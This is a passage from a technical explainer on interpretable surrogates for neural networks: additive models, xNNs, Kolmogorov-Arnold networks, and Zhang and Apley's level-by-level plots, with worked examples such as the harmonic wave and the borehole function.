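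$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x^i)-\hat f(x^i)\big)^2+\lambda\,P(\hat f),$$

where $P$ measures how much structure the surrogate uses and $\lambda$ sets the price of it. A common choice for $P$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of certain weights. It pulls a small weight toward zero as hard as it pulls a large one, so a part that barely improves the fit shrinks to almost nothing.

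The usual training algorithms leave such weights tiny but not exactly zero, so the analyst prunes every part whose weight is below some threshold. The penalty has also shrunk the parts that remain, so it helps to refit them without it.

Finally, the analyst measures fidelity. If it is too low, the surrogate needs more parts or a different structure.

### Additive surrogates for trained networks

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, applied this procedure to trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units each. Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another. Their surrogates were plain additive models. In one version each component was a smooth spline, and in the other it was an average of many small decision trees, which gives a stepped curve.

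On five datasets, these surrogates matched the networks at least as well as three other ways of drawing one curve per input. One was partial dependence, which sets an input to the same value in every row, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. On the Magic dataset, the typical difference from the network's log-odds was about 1.8 for the surrogates and 3.2 for partial dependence.

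Even the best additive surrogate can approximate the network poorly. On data about bicycle rentals, the surrogates typically differed from the network by 0.92. A later version of the paper reports that a network of the same size had a typical error of 0.38 on the actual rental data, less than half as much. An additive surrogate folds what it can of each interaction into its separate curves and loses the rest, which was evidently a lot on this dataset.

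The later version, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), also tested whether such curves describe the network or only the data it was trained on. The test used 50,000 cases generated from a known additive function of eight inputs, plus two irrelevant inputs. An additive model trained directly on the cases had a typical error of 0.02. A network with two layers of 512 units had an error of 0.14, and its additive surrogate had 0.12. A small network with eight units and its surrogate both had an error of 0.46. Since additive models can fit this function almost perfectly, the surrogates' larger errors must come from the networks, whose mistakes a surrogate should reproduce.

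An experiment on data from pneumonia patients, in the 2018 version, supports the same conclusion. Tan and colleagues trained a network on blood oxygen and breathing rates that they had grouped into ranges, then gave the surrogate the original values. The surrogate's curves had steps at the boundaries of the ranges, which it could only have picked up from the network's outputs. The researchers also drew the curves for a medical network at different points in its training. Overtraining mainly made the log-odds more extreme, so the network became too confident. They had expected it to make the curves bumpier.

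Correlated inputs make the curves harder to interpret. In the rental data, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, and retrained the network. A bump appeared in the surrogate's curves for both temperature and "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. The network could have used either input to predict the extra rentals, so the curves don't show whether the network or the surrogate split the effect between them.

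### The explainable neural network

Additive surrogates fail when the inputs interact, and the explainable neural network, or xNN, can represent some interactions by applying its curves to projections. Its formula is

$$\hat f(x)=\mu+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\,h_k(\beta_{k1}x_1+\cdots+\beta_{kd}x_d).$$

Vaughan and colleagues build this as a neural network in three stages. Each of the $K$ units in the projection layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with no activation function. Each sum goes into its own subnetwork, which has one input, one output and no connections to the other subnetworks. The combination layer multiplies each subnetwork's output by a weight $\gamma_k$ and adds the results.

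The subnetworks are ordinary neural networks with, for example, two hidden layers of 25 and 10 units. A subnetwork of this size has 321 adjustable constants, but it has only one input, so a plot of $h_k$ shows everything it does. Readers therefore need only the $K$ curves and the $K$ lists of projection weights. The usual training algorithms for neural networks adjust all the constants together, so the method can handle datasets too large to fit in a computer's memory.

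Vaughan and colleagues put L1 penalties on the weights at both ends of the network. The penalty on the $\beta$ weights leaves few inputs in each projection, and the penalty on the $\gamma$ weights switches off unnecessary subnetworks.

They demonstrate this on simulated data with five inputs, each spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The output is the sum of the first three Legendre polynomials, a line, a parabola and a cubic, each applied to a different input:

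$$y=x_1+\tfrac12(3x_2^2-1)+\tfrac12(5x_3^3-3x_3).$$

The inputs $x_4$ and $x_5$ have no effect on the true function. An xNN with five subnetworks was trained, and only the strength of the penalties was tuned. One subnetwork learned the cubic, with a nonzero weight only for $x_3$. A second learned the parabola for $x_2$, and a third learned the line for $x_1$. The penalty reduced the remaining two to zero, and no projection used $x_4$ or $x_5$. The result is clean, but the problem is easy because the true function is additive and has exactly the form that the model can represent.

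A harder simulation used $\exp(x_1)\sin(x_2)$ plus noise, which no finite sum of smooth ridge functions can equal. The xNN approximated it with two curves, one a function of $-0.43x_1+0.33x_2$ and the other of $0.46x_1+0.34x_2$. Its mean squared error was 0.0122, including 0.01 from the noise. The remaining 0.0022 is less than half a percent of the true function's variance. But a reader of the two curves would not guess that the function is an exponential times a sine. Vaughan and colleagues accept this, and distinguish explaining what a model computes from recovering the process that produced the data.

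The xNN was fitted directly to simulated data in every experiment, including one where it represents a product of two inputs as a difference of parabolas. It was also proposed as a surrogate for a trained network, but studying the resulting loss of accuracy was left for future work. These experiments therefore show that the design can find simple structure, but not that it can describe a trained network faithfully.

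### Adding constraints to the xNN

In *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019) argue that the original xNN is only partly explainable. One problem is that doubling $h_k$ and halving $\gamma_k$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so training can reduce the penalty on $\gamma_k$ just by making the curve larger. Two projections can also be nearly the same, so that a reader can't tell their effects apart, and the curves can be jagged.

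Their version has a constraint for each problem. It rescales every curve to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so the size of $\gamma_k$ shows how much the curve matters. It requires the projections to be perpendicular to one another, which limits their number to the number of inputs. And it penalizes the average squared second derivative of each curve,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_k''(z_k^i)^2,$$

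where $z_k^i$ is the value of projection $k$ for case $i$. A straight line incurs no penalty, and a curve with many sharp bends incurs a large one. The L1 penalties remain.

After training, Yang and colleagues divide each $|\gamma_k|$ by the sum of all of them and call the result the importance ratio. They keep the curves with the largest ratios, enough to account for 95 or 99 percent of the total, and remove the others. They then fix the projections and retrain the rest of the network without the L1 penalties.

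In the first simulation, the true function was a sum of four ridge functions, one of them a sine curve, with perpendicular projections. The constrained xNN recovered all four, while the original xNN split the sine curve between two similar projections. With 10,000 cases, their mean squared errors on test data were 1.004 and 1.005, of which noise accounts for 1, so accuracy alone would have given an analyst no reason to prefer the more readable constrained version.

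The constraints can also reduce accuracy. In another simulation, where the function was a sine of one projection multiplied by an exponential of another, the constrained version had an error of 1.027, compared with 1.003 for the original. This is probably because such a product needs ridge functions along several directions in the same plane, and at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular. Yang and colleagues concede that the requirement may be too strict and suggest using projections that are only nearly perpendicular.

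Yang and colleagues also applied the method to about 7 million loan applications to LendingClub, an online lending company, to predict which ones it approved. Each projection ended up with essentially one input, so the model was additive even though it wasn't required to be. The applicant's risk score had an importance ratio of 45.2 percent, and length of employment had 21.9 percent. An ordinary neural network predicted approvals more accurately. They fitted their model to the loan records, so its curves describe LendingClub's decisions, not the neural network. They too recommend their model as a surrogate without testing it as one.

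### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

An xNN has only one level of curves, and some simple functions need more. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, can have any number of levels. Every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, as in an ordinary network, but each connection has its own adjustable curve instead of a weight. The units only add:

$$x^{(\ell+1)}_j=\sum_i \phi^{(\ell)}_{ji}\big(x^{(\ell)}_i\big).$$

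Liu and colleagues describe a network by the sizes of its layers. The network [2, 5, 1] has 2 inputs, 5 units in the middle and 1 output, so it has $2\times5+5\times1=15$ curves.

Each curve is the sum of a fixed smooth function and a spline:

$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_i c_i B_i(x).$$

Each $B_i$ is a small bump that covers a few neighboring grid intervals, so changing $c_i$ alters the curve only there. Training adjusts the $c_i$ and the two $w$ weights. As earlier curves change, they shift the range of inputs to later ones, so the program moves the grid during training to cover the new range. An analyst can begin with a coarse grid and switch to a finer one later without restarting training.

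Since a curve has no single weight to penalize, Liu and colleagues measure its size by its average absolute value over the data, $|\phi|_1$. They penalize the sum of these sizes, but they found that this was not enough and added a second penalty, the entropy

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|_1}{\sum_j|\phi_j|_1}.$$

Two curves of size 1 have the same total size as one curve of size 2 and another of size 0, but their entropy is about 0.69 instead of 0. Penalizing entropy therefore favors putting everything into one curve. In one test with five middle units and no penalty, all five stayed active and some were very similar. A weak penalty left two active, which were nearly mirror images of each other, and a stronger penalty left only one.

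Pruning then removes whole units, keeping only those with at least one incoming curve and at least one outgoing curve of size above 0.01. After that, the analyst can replace the remaining curves with formulas. For a candidate $F$ such as a sine or a logarithm, the program searches for constants that make $c\,F(ax+b)+d$ match the curve. The analyst can pick the candidates by looking at the plots or ask the program to suggest some.

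Liu and colleagues illustrate these steps with data from $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ and a [2, 5, 1] network. Training with the penalties leaves one useful middle unit, and pruning the other four reduces 15 curves to 3, which look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user replaces the curves with these formulas and retrains only the constants. The error then falls to the limit of the computer's precision, which confirms that the formula is right.

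Pruning sometimes finds a shorter form than a person would. The relativistic formula for adding velocities is $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, and Liu and colleagues needed five levels to build it by hand from additions, multiplications and a division. Pruning produced a network with two levels. They realized afterwards that this made sense, because

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v).$$

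This identity needs only one middle unit, though, and the smallest accurate network they report has two, so pruning produced the right number of levels but not the shortest form.

All of these networks learned directly from data. The same steps would work with a trained network's outputs as the target, but the final check would be weaker. A trained network only approximates the process behind its data, using many S-shaped functions or ReLUs, so no short formula is likely to match it to the limit of numerical precision. The analyst would have to decide how much error to accept, and a repeated run might produce a different formula.

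That decision can make a large difference. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025), which fits KANs to data on materials that turn heat into electricity, accepts a formula for a curve if the r-squared is at least 0.9. At that cutoff, the typical error can be as large as 32 percent of the curve's standard deviation, and the error becomes part of the input to any later curve.

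### Smaller and sparser KANs

Recent work tries to build simplification into training. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) multiplies each curve by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the gates along with the curves and penalizes the expected number of open gates. At the end, each gate is either fully open or fully closed. The method also gives every layer its own output, and training selects which output to use, which determines how many layers the network has.

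On ten standard test formulas, networks with gates alone were smaller than ordinary KANs but less accurate on every one. Networks that could also choose their depth were generally smaller and more accurate. A version that also had shortcuts between layers predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age using 64 curves, with a typical error of 4.87 megapascals, compared with 351 curves and 4.91 megapascals for an ordinary KAN. On a simulated food chain of three species, closing gates made the forecasts worse, sometimes much worse.

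In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), Bagrow and Bongard criticize the practice of replacing curves with formulas after training. A trained spline may have a shape that no simple formula fits, and converting one curve at a time ignores the effect on the rest of the network. They instead give each curve a set of candidate functions from the start of training, including sines, logarithms, polynomials and a spline, each with its own gate. The penalty for an open gate is high for the spline, so training keeps it only where simpler functions don't fit well enough.

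On the concrete data, the typical network of this kind had 61 active curves and an r-squared of 0.894, compared with 448 curves and 0.915 for an ordinary KAN, though 61 curves are still a lot to read. In the new networks, 78 percent of the important curves could each be closely matched by a single elementary function, shifted and rescaled, while practically none could in the ordinary ones. That comparison favors the new method somewhat, since its menu can contain the same functions used in the test.

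The simpler networks also made more plausible predictions. Concrete generally gets stronger as it cures, but when Bagrow and Bongard varied the age of 181 recipes, the ordinary KANs typically predicted that 63.5 percent of them would lose more than 1 megapascal of strength at some point. The new networks typically predicted this for 8.8 percent, although they were slightly less accurate overall. In both papers the networks learned directly from data, so neither shows how well the methods would simplify an already trained network.

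## How does the level-by-level plotting method work?

Zhang and Apley fit what they call an interpretable architecture neural network (IANN) to the outputs of an existing function. The IANN combines only two quantities at a time, so a reader can look at each step of the calculation as a surface. The existing function can be a trained network, although their examples are formulas and fast approximations of computer simulations.

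### One input against a summary of the rest

The first level uses the form $f(x)\approx g\big(x_j,h(x_{\setminus j})\big)$ introduced earlier, where $x_j is a single input and the latent function $h$ summarizes the others. Since $g$ has only two arguments, its graph is a surface, which the analyst can draw in perspective or as a heat map. People easily misjudge heights in a fixed perspective drawing, so Zhang and Apley recommend software that lets the user rotate the surface.

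The IANN consists of two ordinary networks joined by a bottleneck, a layer with only two units. The first network takes all the inputs except $x_j$ and produces a single number, $h$. The bottleneck holds $h$ and the unchanged $x_j$. The second network computes the output from these two numbers, so the other inputs affect the output only through $h$.

Training adjusts both halves together to minimize the mean squared difference from $f$. The training points come from a modified Latin hypercube design. The standard version divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are points and places one point in each slice, so the points cover every range evenly. The analyst then computes the r-squared on a large random sample of new points. This check is essential because the theorem Zhang and Apley cite to support this form is true only in a weaker version.

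Their main example is the harmonic wave,

$$f(x)=x_1\sin\Big(\frac{2\pi x_3}{x_2}+x_4\Big),$$

which gives the height of a wave at one point. The amplitude $x_1$ and the wavelength $x_2$ range from 0.5 to 2, the position $x_3$ from 0 to 1, and the phase $x_4$ from 0 to $\pi$. If $x_1$ is the chosen input, $h$ can be the whole angle inside the sine, and $g$ is then $x_1\sin h$. The fitted network had a test r-squared of 99.8 percent. Its surface is a row of waves that get taller as $x_1$ increases.

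Zhang and Apley also tried singling out each of the other three inputs, but the r-squared was much lower, and they advise against relying on those plots. The formula shows why the fit is poor. Suppose the chosen input is the wavelength $x_2$, so that $h$ has to combine $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the same way for every wavelength. At a wavelength of 0.5, moving the position by 0.1 changes the angle by $0.4\pi$. At a wavelength of 2, the same move changes it by only $0.1\pi$. A change in phase that cancels the move at one wavelength doesn't cancel it at the other, so no single number can summarize position and phase for both.

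### Comparison with plots of one input

The usual plots of an opaque function show one curve per input. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the most popular kind, the partial dependence plot. Its height at each value $z$ is the average output with $x_j$ set to $z$ in every row:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f\big(z,\,x^i_{\setminus j}\big).$$

Goldstein and colleagues proposed drawing a separate curve $f(z,x^i_{\setminus j})$ for each row instead of averaging over the rows. They called these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The partial dependence curve is their average.

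Averaging can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome's slope in $x_2$ is $-5$ when $x_3$ is negative and 5 otherwise. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on these cases. Its partial dependence curve for $x_2$ was nearly flat, but the ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

The harmonic wave has the same problem. For a given row, the ICE curve for $x_1$ is a straight line whose slope is the sine of the angle, which can be anything from $-1$ to 1. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, these slopes average about $-0.05$. Raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 2 therefore lowers the average output by only about 0.08, even though it makes the wave four times as tall.

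The ICE lines show that the effect of $x_1$ varies, but not what it depends on. In the level plot, each ICE line is a slice through the surface at that row's value of $h$. The surface orders the lines by $h$, so a reader can see the slope rise and fall like a sine as $h$ increases.

Partial dependence has a further weakness when inputs are correlated, because it can combine values that never occur together in the data, where the function may be unreliable. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid this. The analyst divides the range of $x_j$ into intervals with boundaries $z_0<z_1<\dots<z_K$. For each row in interval $k$, the analyst computes how much the output changes when $x_j$ moves from the lower boundary to the upper one and the other inputs stay the same. The curve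 at $x$ adds up the average changes in all intervals up to the one that contains $x$:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\Big[f\big(z_k,x^i_{\setminus j}\big)-f\big(z_{k-1},x^i_{\setminus j}\big)\Big]-c.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and the constant $c$ makes the curve average zero over the data. The method moves each row no further than the edges of its own interval. It evaluates the function only twice per row, while a partial dependence curve with 20 points needs 20 evaluations per row.

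Analysts still use ALE. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) uses it with 20 intervals per input to plot effects on the logarithm of patients' relative risk. *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (2025) compares it with partial dependence and a newer method on a small network that predicts cars' fuel economy from four inputs. All three methods gave broadly similar curves, and ALE was closer to the newer method than partial dependence was.

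For the harmonic wave, however, ALE gives almost the same flat line as partial dependence, because it also averages over the other inputs. Apley also defines ALE functions for pairs, triples and larger sets of inputs, and proves that all the ALE functions add up to $f$. All four inputs of the wave interact jointly, so the one-input curves and two-input surfaces cannot add up to the function, and the remaining terms have too many inputs to draw. The level plots can show the whole function, but they depend on how well the IANN fits, whereas the analyst computes ALE and partial dependence directly from $f$.

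### Repeating the split

The first plot leaves $h$ unexplained, and $h$ may still have many inputs. The method therefore splits it in the same way. Writing $h_1$ for the first latent function and $j_1,j_2,\dots$ for the order of the inputs,

$$f\approx g_1(x_{j_1},h_1),\qquad h_1\approx g_2(x_{j_2},h_2),\qquad h_2\approx g_3(x_{j_3},h_3),$$

and so on until only two inputs remain. Each level has one plot, so $d$ inputs need $d-1$ plots. Zhang and Apley call this the original variable hierarchical structure. They fit all the levels at once as one long network with a bottleneck at each level. If they fitted the levels separately, each would approximate the result of an earlier approximation, and the errors would be more likely to build up.

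Zhang and Apley's other structure, the disjoint active subspace hierarchical structure, puts a projection (a weighted sum of inputs) at each level in place of a single input. Each input belongs to exactly one projection, so $p$ projections need $p-1$ plots. An extra layer at the start of the network computes the weighted sums, and the analyst prints the weights under each plot. One of their test functions has nine inputs but three projections, so it takes two plots instead of eight. If every projection contains a single input, the two structures are the same.

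Keeping the projections separate gives a reader only one place to look for each input, but it rules out some simple functions. For example, neither structure can exactly represent $(x_1+x_2)(x_1+x_3)$, the product of two projections that share $x_1$. If $x_1$ comes first, $h$ has to determine $x_2x_3$ when $x_1=0$ and $x_2x_3+x_2+x_3$ when $x_1=1$, and a single continuous scalar function cannot do both. The other choices also fail. Zhang and Apley considered allowing shared inputs but didn't know how to keep the plots easy to interpret.

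### Choosing the order of the inputs

A poor choice of first input ruins the fit, as the harmonic wave shows, so the analyst needs a good order before training. Zhang and Apley find one from the gradient of $f$, the list of its slopes with respect to the inputs. If $f=g(x_j,h(x_{\setminus j}))$ holds exactly, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\setminus j}f(x)=\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}(x)\;\nabla h(x_{\setminus j}),$$

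where $\nabla_{\setminus j}$ contains the slopes for all inputs except $x_j$. The first factor on the right is just a number, and the second is a vector that doesn't depend on $x_j$. So if $x_j$ varies while the other inputs stay fixed, the gradient can change its length or reverse, but it always stays on the same line.

For example, when $x_2=1$, $x_3=0.5$ and $x_4=0$ in the harmonic wave, the slopes for these three inputs are $(1.57,\,-3.14,\,-0.5)$ at $x_1=0.5$ and $(6.28,\,-12.57,\,-2)$ at $x_1=2$. The second vector is four times the first. When $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=0.5$, the slopes for these three inputs are $(0,\,3.14,\,-6.28)$ at $x_4=0$ and $(-1,\,0,\,0)$ at $x_4=\pi/2$. These vectors are perpendicular, so $x_4$ cannot come first.

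*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) had already used this property in a program that searches for formulas that describe data. The program trains a neural network on the data and checks whether the direction of the network's gradient with respect to one group of inputs stays the same when the other inputs change. If it does, the program can replace the group with a single quantity and search for a simpler formula.

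Zhang and Apley measure how nearly the gradients lie on one line. For each candidate $x_j$, they pick many settings of the other inputs. At each setting they compute the gradient $a^m$ for a series of evenly spaced values of $x_j$. Principal component analysis then finds the unit vector $u$ along the line that best fits these gradients. The error is the share of their total squared length that is off the line,

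$$\frac{\sum_m\big\|a^m-u\,(u^{\top}a^m)\big\|^2}{\sum_m\|a^m\|^2},$$

averaged over the settings. (Their formula has an extra constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The candidate with the smallest error comes first.

For later levels, the method varies all the inputs already chosen and examines the gradient for the inputs that would remain after the next choice. In the harmonic wave, once $x_1$ has been chosen, the ratio of the slopes for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is $-x_3/x_2$, which doesn't involve $x_4$. If $x_2$ or $x_3$ is the candidate instead, the ratio of the other two slopes changes with the candidate, so $x_4$ has to be next. The procedure chooses one input at a time and doesn't revisit earlier choices.

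A low error doesn't guarantee a good fit. In the example with $x_4$, the gradients point in perpendicular directions at that one setting, but the error is only about 2 percent because the gradients that point away from the main line are short. The error also depends on the units, since changing an input's units rescales its slope. The r-squared of the fitted network is the better test of whether the order works.

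The ordering step needs only the gradients of $f$, which are easy to compute for a trained network because training uses the same kind of calculation. A variant of the algorithm finds the projections. If two inputs enter $f$ only through the sum $\beta_ax_a+\beta_bx_b$, the chain rule implies that their slopes have the ratio $\beta_a/\beta_b$ everywhere, so a constant ratio suggests that the inputs belong together. In the harmonic wave, the slopes for position and phase have the ratio $2\pi/x_2$, which changes with the wavelength. No other pair has a constant ratio either, and the algorithm found no useful projections. Zhang and Apley recommend trying projections first and returning to single inputs if none fits well.

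### The harmonic wave in three plots

With the order $x_1$, $x_4$, and then $x_2$ and $x_3$, the wave splits exactly into

$$f=x_1\sin h_1,\qquad h_1=x_4+h_2,\qquad h_2=\frac{2\pi x_3}{x_2}.$$

The fitted IANN had a test r-squared of 99.95 percent, slightly better than the one-level fit's 99.8 percent. The nested form is more restrictive than the one-level form, so the difference must come from training.

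The first plot is much like the one described above. For any fixed $h_1$, the output is a straight line in $x_1$, and for any fixed $x_1$ it is a wave in $h_1$. The angle can range from 0 to $5\pi$, so the wave can complete up to two and a half cycles.

The second plot is almost a tilted plane. The latent function $h_1$ changes linearly with both $x_4$ and $h_2$, and its slope in $x_4$ is the same for every value of $h_2$, so $x_4$ only shifts the wave, as a phase does.

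In the third plot, $x_2$ has no effect when $x_3$ is 0 and a large, curved effect when $x_3$ is 1. For any fixed $x_2$, $h_2$ is a straight line in $x_3$, and the line is steeper when $x_2$ is small. In the exact formula, moving $x_3$ from 0 to 1 adds $4\pi$ to the angle when $x_2=0.5$ (two full cycles of the wave in the first plot) but only $\pi$ when $x_2=2$ (half a cycle). So a reader who didn't know the formula could work out that $x_2$ acts as a wavelength, but only by using all three plots together.

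### Surfaces and sums

Each of the level functions $g_1,g_2,\dots$ takes two arguments, so this form is less restrictive than the nested additive form, whose components each take one. A single surface can therefore represent an interaction between its two arguments directly.

To check whether a level reduces to a sum, the analyst plots $g$ against $x_j$ for several fixed values of $h$. If the curves differ only by a vertical shift, then $g(x_j,h)=a(x_j)+b(h)$, and plots of $a$ and $b$ can replace the surface. In the harmonic wave, only the second level passes this test.

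Slices that aren't parallel may still allow the form $F[a(x_j)+b(h)]$, which needs three curves. Udrescu and colleagues test for this with the ratio of the two slopes,

$$\frac{\partial g/\partial x_j}{\partial g/\partial h}=\frac{a'(x_j)}{b'(h)},$$

which has to be a function of $x_j$ alone times a function of $h$ alone. The product $x_1\sin h_1$ passes wherever the ratio exists, but a single formula of this kind works only where the sine keeps the same sign. There the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of the sine goes to minus infinity wherever the sine reaches zero, so the formula cannot cover the whole plot.

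The earlier trick of writing a product as a difference of two parabolas avoids the problem for both $x_1$ times $\sin h_1$ and $x_3$ times $1/x_2$. The whole wave then takes six curves: a reciprocal, a sine and four parabolas. But the three surfaces are easier to read, since few people would recognize an amplitude in the difference between two parabolas.

### The borehole function

Zhang and Apley also apply the method to a standard test function for the flow of water through a borehole between two aquifers, which are underground layers that hold water. Slightly rearranged, the formula on the R documentation page *Borehole Function* is

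$$f=\frac{2\pi\,(H_u-H_l)}{\dfrac{2L}{K_w r_w^2}+\Big(\dfrac{1}{T_l}+\dfrac{1}{T_u}\Big)\log\dfrac{r}{r_w}}.$$

$H_u$ and $H_l$ are the water pressures in the upper and lower aquifers, expressed as heights. $T_u$ and $T_l$ describe how easily water moves through each aquifer. The borehole has radius $r_w$, length $L$ and conductivity $K_w$, and it affects the water out to a distance $r$.

In the text of their paper, Zhang and Apley describe $x_1$ as the borehole's radius, $r_w$, and $x_3$ as the upper aquifer's transmissivity, $T_u$, but their formula swaps the two. Their fitted weights agree with the formula, because the weight of $x_1$ is zero and that of $x_3$ is not.

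The algorithm sorted the eight inputs into four projections, which need three plots. With every input rescaled from 0 to 1, the first projection gives $H_u$ and $H_l$ weights of $-1.225$ and $1.225$, so it is the pressure difference with the sign reversed. The second has a weight of 1.048 for $r_w$ and weights near zero for $r$, $T_u$ and $T_l$. The other two each contain a single input, $L$ and $K_w$. Finding the order took 96 seconds, and fitting the network to 34,000 training points took another 245. On a million random test points, the r-squared was 99.99 percent.

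The formula shows why so few plots are enough. Over the ranges used, the first term in the denominator is always at least 40 times as large as the second. If we drop the second term, we get

$$f\approx\frac{\pi r_w^2K_w(H_u-H_l)}{L},$$

which is never off by more than about 2.5 percent. So the function is nearly a product of four factors, one for each projection, and the three inputs with almost no weight are the ones that dropped out.

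Zhang and Apley also put the group containing each input at the first level in turn, for users who care about one input in particular. The r-squared was always between 99.94 and 99.99 percent, because factors can be taken out of a product in any order. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this function also has a short, strictly additive form, with four curves added inside an exponential.

The IANN's high r-squared is less impressive because the function is close to linear, which makes it an easy test. An ordinary linear model already explained 94.68 percent of the variance, and the IANN explained nearly all of the remaining 5.3 percent. Simon Fraser University's *Borehole Function* page describes a harder version that is more nonlinear and less additive because $K_w$ runs from 1,500 to 15,000 instead of 9,855 to 12,045. This wider range would reduce a linear model's accuracy more than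 an IANN's, since the function remains close to the same product.

### Limits of the form and later work

Zhang and Apley report that for every real function they considered, at least one choice of first input gave an accurate fit. However, it is easy to write down a function for which every choice fails, such as $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. If $x_1$ comes first, $h$ has to determine $x_3x_4$ for the case $x_1=0$ and $x_2+x_3x_4$ for the case $x_1=1$, and therefore both $x_2$ and $x_3x_4$. By symmetry, the same problem arises if any other input comes first. A network could still reach a high r-squared with a complicated enough $h$, but the plots would be hard to read.

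Zhang and Apley suggest an extension that would solve this. Both arguments of $g$ could be latent functions of separate groups of inputs, and each latent function could split again, so that the plots form a tree. In this example, the first plot would show the sum of two latent functions, and the next two would each show a product. They also suggest singling out two inputs per level and controlling $h$ with a slider. That would roughly halve the number of levels and give an exact form for the weighted average $x_1x_2+(1-x_1)x_3$, which the present method cannot represent.

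They also list models trained on observational data as future work, because correlated inputs leave large regions with no data, where the plots would be unreliable. Their tests instead used functions that are meaningful for every combination of inputs. This limitation is relevant to using the method on a typical trained network.

No later paper appears to have applied or extended the method by name. Apley later returned to ALE. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) use it to score how much each input matters. They argue that such scores should not rely on surrogates, which take time to fit and can give results that depend on how the analyst fits them. Their argument concerns scores rather than plots, but an IANN is a surrogate and has the same drawbacks.

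*Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) takes a different approach to the same goal, using a tree in which each node holds a curve for one input. A node contributes the product of the curves on the path from the root to it, and the model adds up these contributions. On simulated data from a robot arm with 32 inputs, a tree that used only two inputs explained 97 percent of the variance. A function tree can represent $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ exactly with four curves. It can only approximate the harmonic wave, which the level plots represent exactly, because $\sin(2\pi x_3/x_2)$ is not a finite sum of products of one-variable functions.

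## How do the plots show the direction and curvature of an effect?

A reader can tell whether an input raises or lowers the output by multiplying the slopes of the plots on the path from the input to the output. Curvature is harder to read because a bend in one plot can cancel a bend in another. Both facts follow from the chain rule. Reading slopes by eye is error-prone, so researchers have also developed ways to prove that an effect never changes direction.

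### Slopes along a path

Suppose $f(x)=g(h(x))$, with an inner curve $h$ and an outer curve $g$. The chain rule gives

$$f'(x)=g'(h(x))\,h'(x).$$

The output rises with $x$ where both curves rise or both fall, and it falls where one rises and the other falls. Each further level multiplies the slope by another factor, so the reader only has to count the falling curves. The output rises with $x$ if the count is even and falls if it is odd.

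In the level plots of Zhang and Apley, each input appears in only one plot, so it has only one path to the output. For an input $x_k$ that first appears at the third level,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}=\frac{\partial g_1}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial g_2}{\partial h_2}\cdot\frac{\partial g_3}{\partial x_k}.$$

The third plot alone isn't enough to determine the direction of the effect, because if we replace $h_2$ with $-h_2$ in both plots that contain it, the third plot turns upside down but $f$ stays the same.

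The slope of an outer curve also has to be read at the inputs the curve actually receives. The parabola $h^2$ falls and then rises, but if $h$ is always positive, only the rising half matters.

If the path starts with a projection $z=\beta_1x_1+\cdots+\beta_dx_d$, the slope of $g(z)$ in $x_j$ is $\beta_j\,g'(z)$. Two inputs whose weights have opposite signs therefore change the output in opposite directions at every point.

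### Two sources of curvature

Differentiating again gives

$$f''(x)=g''(h)\,h'(x)^2+g'(h)\,h''(x).$$

The first term is the bend in the outer curve multiplied by the square of the inner slope. The second is the bend in the inner curve multiplied by the outer slope. The effect can therefore be curved even when the inner curve is a straight line, as it was for $-x_2$ inside the exponential in the first worked example. Two bends can also cancel completely, as in $\log(\exp(x))=x$.

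This happened in Zhang and Apley's fit to their nine-input test function, where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the three projections:

$$f=\big[7\exp(-4v_3^2)+v_2-1.5\big]\,(v_1-0.3)^2.$$

With $v_1$ and $v_3$ fixed, the true function is a straight line in $v_2$. The fitted network had a test r-squared of 99.98 percent, but its plots showed the output as slightly concave (bending downward) in the latent function $h_1$, and $h_1$ as slightly convex (bending upward) in $v_2$. The two bends nearly cancelled, so a reader who looked only at the plot of $h_1$ against $v_2$ would have wrongly reported that $v_2$ has a curved effect.

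The sign of the curvature is certain when both terms have the same sign:

| Outer curve $g$ | Inner function $h$ | $g(h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| convex and never falling | convex | convex |
| convex and never rising | concave | convex |
| concave and never falling | concave | concave |
| concave and never rising | convex | concave |

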